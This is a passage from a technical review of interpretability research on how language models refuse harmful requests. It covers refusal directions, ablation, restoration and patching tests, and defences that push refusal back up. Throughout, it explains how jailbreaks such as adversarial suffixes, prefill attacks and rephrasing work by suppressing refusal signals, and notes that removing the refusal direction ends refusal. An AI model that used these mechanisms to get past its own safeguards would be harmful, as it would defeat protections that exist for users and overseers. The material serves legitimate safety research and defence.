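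cos(x, v) stays the same when u is removed, and cos(x, u) stays the same when v is removed.

The optimisation found several directions that approximately met this criterion, relative to both the difference-in-means direction and one another. Removing any of them ended refusal more often than removing a random direction did, although each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way, which suggests that those are versions of one signal while the independent directions contribute separately.

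An optimiser searching thousands of dimensions might find directions that control refusal when a researcher manipulates them but that the model never uses. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore tested whether text alone could change activity along one of the independent directions. They produced adversarial suffixes that sharply lowered this activity and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. So a prompt can change activity along this direction, but the same suffixes may also have lowered the projection onto the usual refusal direction. They therefore aren't a clear example of a jailbreak that works without lowering that projection.

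The search may also have favoured directions with similar effects, because every search used the same target answers. The researchers generated these answers with models after removing or adding the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using these targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

### Whether to refuse and how to refuse

Some of these directions also affect the wording of a refusal. When Joad and colleagues added the direction from requests that treat the model as human, the refusals emphasised that the model is not a person. Adding the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

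In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) separated Gemma-2 9B's refusals of harmful requests from its refusals of questions about itself, such as what its system prompt contains. They identified 250 sparse autoencoder features for each kind of refusal and removed one set at a time.

| Features removed | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about the model |
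|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

The two kinds of refusal evidently rely on partly different features. However, the fall to 35% is mostly a change in wording. As judged by a language model, outright refusals fell from 65% to 40% while evasive answers rose from 35% to 50%, and the tested model's answers revealed little more than before. The harmful-content features had a clearer effect on what the model provided. Each of these tests used only 10 to 20 prompts.

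In another experiment, they added the harmful-content direction while Gemma was refusing questions about itself. It still refused more than 80% of them, but it began talking about harm and illegality. Such words rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with about 1 to 2 with random vectors of the same length. This suggests the direction carries information about the reason for refusing, or at least about the vocabulary that goes with it. The direction could still influence the decision to refuse, because the model was already refusing these questions and adding the direction could do little to increase refusals. When Khindkar and Povarova instead turned up the harmful-content features on 50 harmless questions, Gemma refused eight of them, including one about learning Spanish. Random features produced no refusals in 150 attempts.

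Kazei goes further and argues that the direction he studied controls how an answer opens, not the computation behind it. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal, as described earlier, produced refusal-like openings far more often than complete refusals. Pushing it strongly away from refusal made it attempt an answer but did not change what it knew. On 30 questions the model had refused, none of the new answers opened with refusal words, and 77% were wrong. On 30 questions it had answered correctly, the same push left 93% of the answers correct.

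Kazei also tried a direction from a sparse autoencoder feature and one found by optimisation. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each turned about a third of the wrong answers into refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations did the same. He says this is consistent with the whole effect passing through the first token, but cautions that the samples were too small to show that the methods are equivalent.

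His direction comes from the end of the network and concerns questions the model can't answer. He did not test whether it overlaps with the direction for safety refusals. Arditi and colleagues usually took theirs from earlier layers, and they removed it at every token of the prompt and the answer, so the removal could have changed much more than the answer's opening. But if safety refusals do depend heavily on their first words, a jailbreak that lowers the projection might work mainly by changing how the answer begins. Raising the projection again could then restore the opening but not the refusal, which is a good reason to score whole answers.

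### Features that take over

Some models can compensate for losing a component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises earlier work on this, including a study of a small language task in which backup attention heads became active after researchers removed the heads that normally performed it. Similarly, if either of two components is enough to cause refusal, removing only one has no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it plays no part.

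Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report something similar for refusal. They searched Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B for sets of sparse autoencoder features whose removal made the models answer harmful requests. Removing these sets worked for 33% of 861 requests in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features worked for five requests in Gemma and none in Llama.

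Many of the features they had identified were inactive on these prompts, including 77 of the 110 in Llama. Removing an inactive feature should have no effect, so the researchers repeated the removal with only the active ones. The number of successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Their explanation is that removing the active features causes some of the inactive ones to switch on and restore refusal. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features did become active after the removal.

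It is less clear that these features are a backup system for recognising harm. In Llama, about 97% of those that switched on did so at the token that marks the start of the text. That token comes before the user's request, so its activation can't contain information about the request. The features may have switched on as a side effect of the removal and influenced refusal from there. In Gemma, at least, they can affect refusal, because forcing them on at the opening token made the model call meditation harmful or refuse to discuss it. Prakash and colleagues also note that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can share only about 30% of their features, so a repeat of the study might not find the same sets.

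Some of the parts of a model that write to the refusal direction are also redundant. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) divided four models into their attention and feed-forward blocks and removed the refusal component from the output of some blocks but not others. Removing it from 28% to 48% of the blocks before the chosen layer achieved 88% to 101% of the full effect. Removing it from only the remaining blocks did almost nothing in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini. In Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-4B it led to harmful answers 18% and 35% of the time, so the signal appears to be spread more widely in those models.

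In an informal replication on Llama-3.1 8B, removing each layer's own difference-in-means direction ended almost all refusals. This worked just as well without the removal at layer 12, the source of the most effective single direction. The result suggests redundancy across layers, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the residual stream carries activations from one layer to the next and neighbouring layers are likely to have similar directions. The removals on either side of layer 12 would therefore have eliminated most of the same component.

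The mediator diagram is compatible with several blocks redundantly writing to the same direction. If ten blocks contribute to the projection and a jailbreak suppresses six of them, the jailbreak still works by lowering the projection. Independent directions, and features that take over when others become inactive, are a bigger problem because they let the model refuse through a path that bypasses this projection.

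### How a jailbreak could lower the projection and work another way

Suppose that a model refuses when the sum of two signals, A and B, exceeds 5.5. A is the projection onto the usual refusal direction, and B is activity along an independent one. The numbers are invented, but adding the signals is a reasonable starting point because when Wollschläger and colleagues removed several independent directions together, the effects accumulated.

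| Run | A | B | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Harmless request, A added | 6 | 0 | 6 | Refuses |
| Plain harmful request | 6 | 4 | 10 | Refuses |
| Plain harmful request, A removed | 0 | 4 | 4 | Answers |
| Jailbroken request | 5 | −1 | 4 | Answers |
| Jailbroken request, A restored | 6 | −1 | 5 | Answers |
| Jailbroken request, B restored | 5 | 4 | 9 | Refuses |

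In this model, direction A passes both of Arditi and colleagues' tests. Removing it ends refusal of the harmful request, and adding it causes refusal of the harmless one. The jailbreak also lowers A from 6 to 5, so a researcher who measured only the projection onto A would see the expected fall. But the jailbreak succeeds because it pushes B below its level on harmless requests, perhaps by strengthening a tendency to comply. Returning A to its plain-prompt value is not enough to restore refusal.

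A larger fall in A would not show that the jailbreak works by lowering A. If the jailbreak lowered A to 0 and B to −1, restoring A would bring the sum to only 5. If it lowered A to 0 and left B at 4, restoring A would bring the sum back to 10 and the model would refuse. The removal and addition tests give the same results in both cases because neither test involves the jailbreak. Telling the cases apart requires a restoration test.

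## Restoring the direction on jailbroken prompts

In a restoration test, researchers leave the jailbreak in the prompt but raise the projection onto the refusal direction to its value without the jailbreak, then check whether the model refuses again. Several published interventions are similar, but they change more than the projection or change it by a different amount.

### Raising the projection to its plain-prompt value

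The test needs a refusal direction r̂, a layer, and one or more tokens that both prompts contain, such as the post-instruction tokens. For each request, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the plain prompt and record the projection at the chosen layer and token. Call this value p*.
2. Run the jailbroken prompt as far as the same layer and token, where the activation is x.
3. Replace x with x′ = x + (p* − r̂ᵀx) r̂.
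4. Let the model continue normally, and score the complete answer as a refusal, harmful compliance or neither.

Since r̂ has length one, the new projection is r̂ᵀx + (p* − r̂ᵀx) = p*. If the projection is 6 on the plain prompt and 2 on the jailbroken one, the researcher adds 4r̂. For another request, where the jailbreak lowers the projection only from 6 to 5, the researcher adds r̂.

The answer tokens are harder to use. The model refuses the plain prompt, so a p* taken from its answer would reflect a refusal already under way. Copying that p* into the jailbroken run could cause a refusal regardless of what the jailbreak had changed.

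A simpler intervention adds the same vector to every prompt. Ball and colleagues did this when they subtracted jailbreak vectors. The size of the added vector doesn't depend on how far the jailbreak lowered the projection on a given request, and a large enough vector makes a model refuse almost anything. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that adding the refusal direction to Qwen3-14B cut the share of harmless requests it answered from 94% to 1%. An addition that strong would probably stop most jailbreaks, however they worked. The model would refuse because the added vector outweighed whatever the jailbreak did, so the refusals would not show that the intervention had reversed the jailbreak's own effect.

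### Telling a repair from an override

Raising the projection to p* and no further guards against the crudest kind of override. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* shows how much the strength of the intervention matters. In prefill attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding a harm direction to the answer's activations restored refusal on 48% of harmful requests and made the model refuse 12% of benign ones. At 1.5 times that strength, these figures rose to 74% and 28%. At twice the original strength, the model's output collapsed.

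Even a matched dose could give a misleading result, because r̂ may mix recognised harm with refusal. In the invented example with two jailbreaks, raising the projection to exactly 7.21 still pushed recognised harm above its plain-prompt value, and that excess could cause the model to refuse.

Comparing r̂ with random directions of equal size tests whether any disturbance of the activation would have ended the jailbreak. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, random directions restored refusal 14% of the time on average, against 48% for the harm direction. But the rate for individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so a comparison with only one of them could have made the harm direction look much better than random or no better at all. In the same paper, replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with an average from harmful prompts restored refusal every time, but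 so did an average from harmless prompts. Evidently, interrupting the attack was enough to restore refusal, and the content of the replacement hardly mattered.

To test whether the edit causes refusals regardless of content, researchers can apply it to benign requests inside the same jailbreak. If they restore each request's projection to its own plain-prompt value, the model should still answer under any of the three causal diagrams, so a refusal would be a side effect of the edit. This control is easy to pass, however, because the jailbreak may have hardly changed a benign request's projection, leaving almost nothing to restore.

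A more demanding test is to give benign requests the same increase as the harmful ones. If the model still answers the benign requests, the increase restores refusal only for harmful ones, which is good evidence of a repair. If the model refuses the benign requests too, the result is ambiguous. Arditi and colleagues' suffix lowered activity along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, so the same increase would take both kinds of request to about the same value. A model whose refusals depended entirely on that value would then refuse both.

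Where the direction is added also affects this control. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* compared adding the harm direction at every token with adding it only to the answer. Adding it at every token restored refusal on 58% of harmful requests instead of 48%, but raised refusal of benign requests from 12% to 40%. The paper attributes this to a change in how the model reads the benign request.

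Researchers also need to test restoration on requests that they did not use to compute the direction or choose the layer. If they try many layers and report the one where restoration worked best, the figure will be too high even if the direction is sound. When *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* used 200 requests to compute the harm direction and 100 others to test it, restoration fell only a little, to 42%, while random directions gave 13%.

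Output quality needs a separate check, because an edit that makes the model ramble also lowers harmful compliance. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* deals with a similar problem by using only doses below the point where the model stops carrying out benign tasks. Beyond that point, refusal and ability fail together, so a change in refusal is hard to interpret.

The last control is the reverse test, which lowers the projection on a plain prompt to its value under the jailbreak, whereas the removal test lowers it to zero. The reverse test shows whether a drop of that size is enough to end refusal when nothing else has changed.

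### Calculating how much passes through the projection

Suppose researchers run both tests on 100 harmful requests, with the following invented results.

| Refusal rate | Projection at its plain-prompt value | Projection at its jailbroken value |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt** | 98% (no intervention) | 35% (reverse test) |
| **Jailbroken prompt** | 70% (restoration test) | 10% (no intervention) |

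The jailbreak lowers the refusal rate from 98% to 10%, a drop of 88 percentage points. Restoring the projection raises the rate to 70%, which recovers 60 of those points, so 68% of the effect passes through the projection. The other 28 points are the direct effect. In the reverse test, lowering the projection reduces refusal from 98% to 35%, a drop of 63 points, or 72% of the jailbreak's effect.

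The two shares would be equal in a linear system, where a given change in the projection always has the same effect on refusal. Here they differ because the jailbreak's other changes are present during restoration and absent during the reverse test. To see how this creates a gap, suppose each request has a fixed outcome in each condition, and neither the lower projection nor the other changes ever cause a refusal. The requests then fall into a few groups, and different mixtures of these groups can give the same four refusal rates.

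| What ends refusal of the request | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| The lower projection, but not the other changes | 60 | 40 |
| The other changes, but not the lower projection | 25 | 5 |
| Either one alone | 3 | 23 |
| Only the two together | 0 | 20 |
| Nothing (the model refuses even under the jailbreak) | 10 | 10 |
| **Requests refused on the plain prompt** | **98** | **98** |

Restoration brings back refusal on requests where the projection alone matters (60 in mixture A, 40 in mixture B) and where the jailbreak needs both changes (0 and 20), so the total is 60 in each mixture. The reverse test ends refusal where the projection alone matters and where either change is enough (3 and 23), so the total is 63 in each. The gap of three points is the difference in size between the group where either change is enough and the group that needs both. Two nearly equal shares therefore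 don't show that the projection and the other changes act independently, since 43 requests in mixture B depend on some combination of them.

Researchers can tell the mixtures apart by comparing the two tests on each request where the jailbreak worked, rather than comparing averages. If the model answers in the reverse test and refuses after restoration, the projection alone explains the result. If it answers in both tests, either change was enough. If it refuses in both, the jailbreak needed both changes together. A model's answers also vary between runs, so researchers need to run each request several times, and with only 100 requests a gap of three points could easily be chance.

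The 68% share bears on how jailbreaks work, while the 72% measures how vulnerable plain prompts are to a fall of that size. Researchers should also calculate and report these shares for harmful compliance.

### Reading the result

The table applies when researchers have matched the dose, compared the result with the effect of random directions and checked that the answers are coherent. The benign requests are wrapped in the same jailbreak as the harmful ones and receive the same increase along the refusal direction.

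| Does the model refuse the harmful requests again? | Does it refuse the benign requests? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The jailbreak works at least partly by lowering the projection. The share restored estimates how much. |
| Yes | Yes | The projection can still cause refusal under the jailbreak. This could be a repair or an override, and returning benign requests to their own plain-prompt values helps to separate the two. |
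| No | No | There is no evidence for the claim at this layer and token. The common-cause or readout diagram may be right, or the test may have missed a true mediator. |
| No | Yes | The edit can cause refusal, so an ineffective layer or token is an unlikely excuse. The jailbreak probably suppresses refusal of the harmful requests by another route. |

Partial results are more likely than clean ones, and a jailbreak may work through the projection on some requests and not on others.

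A true mediator can fail the test if researchers edit the wrong tokens or layers. *Question, Then Affirm* copied whole activations in Qwen3.5-VL-27B from reworded requests that the model answered into the original requests, which it refused. Changing the activation of a single punctuation mark ended refusal in none of seven cases. At most layers, changing the activation of the prompt's last token ended it in four. Changing the activations of the last 22 tokens ended it in all seven. In a different set of cases, the paper copied the last two tokens' activations from refused requests into answered ones. This had almost no effect on the first word of the answer in the first 24 of the model's 64 layers, but from layer 51 it closed nearly 90% of the gap. If copying the entire activation at some layer has no effect, restoring one component of it there is unlikely to have one either.

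The right place to restore the direction also depends on the jailbreak. In a prefill attack, the attacker's words come after the whole prompt and don't change its activations, so there is nothing to restore at the post-instruction tokens. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found that adding the harm direction to the prompt had no effect on this attack. Adding it to the first half of the answer restored refusal 42% of the time, and adding it to the second half did so 6% of the time, even at double strength. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) claims in its subtitle that answer release is "more local" than refusal restoration. If that holds for jailbreaks, lowering the projection at one token could end refusal even though raising it there would not bring refusal back. The restoration and reverse tests would then give conflicting results for reasons unrelated to whether the direction mediates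 the jailbreak.

Later layers can also undo an edit made at a single layer. Researchers can check by recording the projection in the layers after the edit. If it drops again, they can hold it at its plain-prompt value over several layers. But if those layers include ones near the end of the network, the restoration may only change the opening of the answer.

Finally, the jailbreak may work through several directions, including r̂. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, adding the full average difference between the activations of normal refusals and attacked answers restored refusal on 74% of unseen requests, compared with 42% for the harm direction and none for a random vector of the same length. The lost refusal evidently involves more than the harm direction. When a jailbreak works through several directions, restoring r̂ alone can fail even though the drop along r̂ is part of the cause.

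### A near match in models that see images

The published experiment closest to the restoration formula uses models that accept pictures as well as text. Such a model may refuse a harmful request in text but answer it when a picture accompanies it, so the text alone can serve as the plain prompt. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) took harmful prompts with pictures and subtracted the average activation for those a model had refused from the average for those it had answered. They scaled the difference to length one to get a vector d that points from refusal towards compliance, roughly the reverse of a refusal direction.

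They then measured how far each picture moved the activation along d at the last token. If h is the activation with the picture and h₀ the activation without it, the shift is

s = dᵀ(h − h₀),

and they replaced h with h − s d. The projection onto d becomes dᵀh − dᵀ(h − h₀) = dᵀh₀, which is its text-only value. This is the restoration formula with d in place of r̂ and dᵀh₀ in place of p*.

The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave harmful answers on two collections of harmful prompts with pictures.

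| Part of the shift removed | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| Half | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| Four fifths | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| All | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Same amount along a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Harmful answers fell steadily as Wei and colleagues removed more of the shift, and the random direction had almost no effect, so general disruption can't explain the result. They also added the average shift of successful jailbreaks to harmful prompts that the model had refused. This turned 79.9% of them into jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for a random direction. This is not an exact reverse of the first test, because these prompts already had pictures and the researchers used an average shift instead of each prompt's own.

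These results aren't enough to calculate what share of the jailbreaks' effect passes through d, because we would also need to know how often the model gives harmful answers to the text alone. On HADES, the edit lowered the rate of harmful answers from 84.9% to 12.4%, a drop of 72.5 points. If the model never gave harmful answers to the text alone, the share would be 72.5/84.9 = 85%. If it did so 30% of the time, the share would be 72.5/(84.9 − 30) = 132%, meaning the edit made the model safer than it was without the picture.

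Such an overshoot is possible because the researchers edited every layer where the picture's shift was closely enough aligned with d, and the residual stream carries each edit forward to later layers. If they measured the shifts in an unedited run, subtracting the full shift at each of these layers could take the projection past its text-only value.

The edit is also likely to produce refusals because the direction points from refused prompts toward answered ones, and the edit moves activations back along it. Using a refusal direction computed from plain prompts would make the test more independent.

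The evidence on benign requests is limited. The model's scores on three standard tests barely changed, but the researchers applied the edit only where the cosine between the picture's shift and d exceeded 0.2, and for benign prompts it was usually below 0.1. The stable scores therefore mostly show that the edit was rarely applied to benign prompts. Lowering the threshold to zero reduced the model's score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 64.0 to 59.3. The study has no benign requests in the same jailbreak formats, so it can't show whether an edit large enough to stop a jailbreak would also stop a harmless answer. The scoring also counts a response as a refusal unless at least two of three judges call it harmful, so evasive or confused answers count as refusals.

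In another experiment, the text was harmless and only the picture conveyed the harmful request, so the text-only value came from a prompt the model had no reason to refuse. The edit still cut harmful answers from 67.0% to 35.3% on HADES and from 67.2% to 19.1% on MM-SafetyBench. With the shift along d removed, the model may have refused because it recognised the harm. It may also have answered as if it could not see the picture, which would count as safe without being a refusal.

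### Making up a shortfall along the refusal direction

*Question, Then Affirm* comes closest to running this test with text-only prompts. It uses 13 requests that Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused as originally worded but answered in two reworded forms. For one of these forms, the researchers added back part of the difference in activations between the original and the reworded request, which restored refusal in 11 of the 13 cases. When they first removed the component of this edit along the refusal direction, the edit restored refusal in only one case.

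The same edit did not restore refusal in any of the 13 cases in the other form, which started with a lower projection onto the refusal direction. When the researchers also added enough along the refusal direction to make up the difference, refusal returned in 11 cases. When they added an equal amount along a random direction instead, it returned in one. In these cases, then, whether the edit worked depended on the amount along the refusal direction.

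The researchers made up the shortfall on top of another edit, so this is not a full restoration test. It shows that a higher projection was necessary for that combination to work, but not that it would have been enough alone. They also used only a few cases, selected because the model refused the original and answered both rewordings. They write that their results do not imply that a single direction fully determines refusal.

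To test a possible defence, they averaged the full difference between originals and rewordings over the 13 cases and added it to new requests. The model refused again in 11 of 15 unseen cases, compared with at most two for any random direction. They also ran a less common test, adding the vector to benign requests reworded in the same way, and the model newly refused only two of 26. This matches the first row of the outcome table, with the important difference that the vector has a fixed size and contains much more than a refusal direction.

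### Fixed pushes as defences

Unlike a causal test, a defence can rely on an override as long as it reduces harmful answers and the model remains useful. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) built a permanent push towards the refusal direction into the weights of nine chat models, a method they call rank-one safety injection. The table gives results for five of the models on harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and on ordinary harmless instructions.

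| Model | Jailbreak success before | Jailbreak success after | Harmless instructions answered before | Harmless instructions answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 42.3% | 8.2% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 14.8% | 1.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 91.8% | 58.8% | 98.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.7% | 36.7% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Yi 6B | 89.4% | 44.6% | 99.6% | 97.7% |

Restoring the direction does not make these models refuse everything, so it is unlikely that it simply forces refusal regardless of the prompt. One explanation is that many jailbroken requests have projections just below the level at which the model refuses, so a small increase is enough to cause refusal, while harmless instructions have projections far below that level. This would fit the claim that jailbreaks work by lowering the projection. But a small increase could also restore refusal if the jailbreak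 worked mainly in another way and left refusal only slightly too weak.

The method does more than restore the direction, because it also increased refusals of plain harmful requests, where no jailbreak had lowered the projection. Yi 6B refused 81.3% of these requests before the change and 99.5% after it. Abu Shairah and colleagues also applied the method to models that developers had deliberately trained not to refuse. One of these, a version of Llama-3.1 8B, went from refusing 65.8% of plain harmful requests to refusing all of them.

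The main experiments lack the controls needed to distinguish between the explanations. The researchers did not match the amount of the refusal direction they added to the drop under each jailbreak, compare the results with adding a random direction, or test harmless requests inside the jailbreaks. It is also unclear why Qwen2.5 7B still complied with more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts. The added amount may have been too small for those prompts, or they may not have depended on this direction.

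In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that jailbreaks change instead of starting from a refusal direction. They compared activations on the words of the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it, and used statistical tests to select the sparse autoencoder features that changed consistently. Their defence reverses the average change in those features while the model is running. They point out that, for a given set of features and strength, this amounts to adding one fixed vector, so the correction does not adjust to how much the jailbreak changed the activations for each prompt.

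The researchers learned the vector from five types of jailbreak and tested it on 13, in four models. It also worked on types they hadn't used to learn it, including ones that rewrite the request completely. For the same loss of usefulness, it generally made the models safer than adding an ordinary difference-in-means vector did. This suggests that different jailbreaks share changes that a defender can reverse. It doesn't show that these changes are specifically in the refusal direction, because the researchers chose features by how they responded to jailbreaks, not by their effect on refusal.

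Their measurements also suggest that safety could improve without repairing refusal. As the models became safer, their ability to follow ordinary instructions fell roughly in proportion, while their general knowledge changed much less. Many jailbreaks work by giving the model instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may carry out less of the jailbreak. Its safety score would then improve even if it did not refuse, because the score measures how much harmful help an answer contains.

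Assogba and colleagues tried the same comparison without the sparse autoencoder, adding back the average change in the activations themselves. Safety stopped improving as they increased the strength of this addition. With the sparse autoencoder, effective protection often required tens to hundreds of features. The average change at the request's tokens is evidently a poor guide to what a defender should restore, perhaps because it mixes the loss of refusal with the added text's other effects.

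## Replacing activations and features with those of a refused prompt

A restoration test changes one number, the projection, and leaves the rest of the activation as the jailbreak made it, while activation patching can change much more. Researchers run the plain prompt, which the model refuses, and store its activations. They then run the successful jailbreak and overwrite some of its activations with the stored ones. If the model now refuses, the copied activations contain something sufficient to restore refusal.

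Researchers can copy a whole activation from the refused prompt, the output of one attention head, or only the component along one direction. Patching along the refusal direction is the restoration test. Patching along other directions lets researchers look for what the jailbreak changed without assuming that the refusal direction is what matters.

Kumar and Ahuja prefer patching to adding a vector, because adding a vector requires choosing its size and which tokens receive it. Patching copies a separate value for each token from the plain prompt, so it has little effect on tokens where the jailbreak changed little. The model also produced each copied value for a real prompt. The resulting activation may still be unusual, because it combines the copied component with the rest of the activation from the jailbreak prompt.

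Patching is simplest when two prompts have the same structure and each token in one has a counterpart in the other. Kumar and Ahuja note that researchers usually choose closely matched prompts for this reason, and cite a 2024 guide by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, for the standard method. A plain prompt of 15 tokens and a jailbreak of 300 have only the post-instruction tokens in common, so their other tokens do not line up.

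### Tracing refusal from the harmful word

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the matching problem by using pairs of short requests that differed in a key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They used a method called causal tracing, in which they copied activations from the harmful request into the harmless one, three layers at a time, and recorded whether the model refused the harmless one.

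Copying activations from before the harmful word had no effect, because they are identical in the two requests. Copying them at the word itself caused refusals even in early layers, as expected, since the requests first differ there. Copying them at the next token did almost nothing in early layers but had a strong effect in the middle layers. At later tokens the effect weakened and moved to deeper layers, then partly recovered at the last token.

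In Llama-3.2 3B, copying activations from three layers at the token after the harmful word caused refusals over 60% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 30% for the last token. This suggests that a refusal direction taken from the last token may capture a weaker version of a signal the model forms earlier. When Hu and colleagues copied six tokens at once in Qwen2.5 3B, the group ending at the last token did slightly better than the group around the harmful word. They note that the two groups overlapped because the requests were short.

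These experiments add refusal to harmless requests, so, like the addition test, they show what can cause refusal but not what a jailbreak changes. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial suffixes suppress the signal at the end of the prompt while the earlier signal survives. As evidence, they trained a detector on middle-layer activations from ordinary prompts, with jailbreaks filtered out. In Llama-3.1 8B, it flagged 85.4% of prompts with adversarial suffixes, while a difference-in-means direction at the last token flagged 0.4%. Both used a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless test prompts.

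That contrast is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it seems. The last-token direction flagged only 13.3% of plain harmful requests, so it was a poor detector even without an attack. The suffixes also failed on this model about 88% of the time, so most of the prompts that the detector caught were not successful jailbreaks. A detector that responded to recognised harm would do just as well as one that responded to a refusal signal. Researchers would need to patch the jailbroken prompts themselves to find out whether the earlier signal could still cause refusal.

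### Features upstream of refusal

Copying a whole activation doesn't show which part of it matters. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into features, which several researchers have used to look for what drives the refusal direction in earlier layers.

As Kumar and Ahuja describe it, the method in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) estimates how much a small increase in each earlier feature would raise the projection onto the refusal direction at the last token of a later layer. It averages this effect over the tokens of the prompt. Adding the features with the largest estimated effects made the model refuse on three hand-picked prompts.

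Three prompts are very few, and the method does not explain why a particular jailbreak succeeded. But it connects individual features to the projection. If a jailbreak suppressed these features, the projection would fall as a result, and restoring them should raise it again.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a similar chain in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. In each layer, they shortlisted the ten features most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They then estimated which of these had the largest effect on whether an answer began like a refusal, repeating the search for each of seven categories of harmful request. They treated the features that appeared in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as refusal features, and the rest, which were specific to certain categories, as harm features.

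To test whether the harm features drive the refusal features, they multiplied the harm features' activity by −3 and measured the refusal features at the post-instruction tokens. For comparison, they did the same with a random set of 100 times as many features.

| Effect of suppressing features | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features, harm features suppressed | 48% | 51% |
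| Fall in refusal features, random features suppressed | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in the probability of "I" as the first word, harm features suppressed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in the probability of "I" as the first word, random features suppressed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that recognising harm causes the model to refuse plain prompts. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. A sparse autoencoder feature is normally zero or positive, so multiplying its activity by −3 gives it values that no prompt would produce. A jailbreak that only weakens the feature may have a smaller effect.

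Yeo and colleagues then studied jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request by rephrasing it. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite each request so that its harm was plain, kept the requests that the model then refused, and compared the features' activity in the two versions.

| Fall in activity when the request is disguised | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 49% |
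| Gemma-2 2B, jailbreak failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, jailbreak succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, jailbreak failed | 10% | 5% |

In both models, refusal features fell about four times as far in successful jailbreaks as in failed ones. Llama's harm features hardly changed, which is consistent with jailbreaks breaking the link between recognising harm and refusing. In Gemma, the harm features fell too. Yeo and colleagues traced most of the large differences to the final template tokens, and suggest that some of Gemma's harm features may influence refusal directly. The label "harm" may therefore be misleading for those features, because the researchers shortlisted every feature for its closeness to the refusal direction and then assigned labels by how many categories shared each one.

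A result with adversarial suffixes also suggests a broken link between harm features and refusal. In one Gemma example, the suffix suppressed the refusal features, and suppressing the harm features as well made little further difference. The suffix may have stopped the harm features from influencing refusal, or it may have left the refusal features so weak that they could not fall much further.

Yeo and colleagues did not restore the refusal features on jailbroken prompts, so their jailbreak comparison is observational. The readout diagram could also explain why the features fall further when a jailbreak works.

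### How LOCA builds an explanation

Kumar and Ahuja intervene on the jailbroken prompt itself. Their method, LOCA, looks for the smallest set of feature changes that makes the model refuse one particular jailbreak. They took jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection and kept the pairs in which a model refused the plain prompt but gave harmful help under the jailbreak. For each pair, LOCA works at one layer and follows these steps:

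1. **Match the tokens.** LOCA stretches or shrinks the plain request to the length of the jailbroken one by repeating or skipping tokens. It matches the post-instruction tokens one to one.
2. **Measure the gap.** It computes the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer on the two prompts.
3. **Rank the possible changes.** For every token and every feature, it estimates how much the gap would shrink if that feature took its plain-prompt value at that token.
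4. **Make the best change.** It patches that one feature at that one token and leaves the others alone.
5. **Repeat.** It recalculates the gap and the ranking with the change in place, then picks the next one, up to 20 changes.

Running the model once for every possible change would take far too long, so step 3 uses an approximation:

estimated change in the gap = (slope of the gap along the feature) × (plain value − jailbroken value).

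Suppose raising a feature by one unit would shrink the gap by 0.5, and the feature is 2 units higher on the plain prompt. The estimated change in the gap is −0.5 × 2 = −1. Another feature might have a steeper slope of −2 but be only 0.1 units higher on the plain prompt, so its estimated change is −0.2. LOCA would choose the first feature, because the estimate depends on both how strongly a feature affects the output and how much it differs between the two prompts.

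The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant over the whole change. Kumar and Ahuja checked this on 28,000 patches in Llama-3.1 8B, where the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81. The estimates were least accurate at layer 3, the earliest one they tested.

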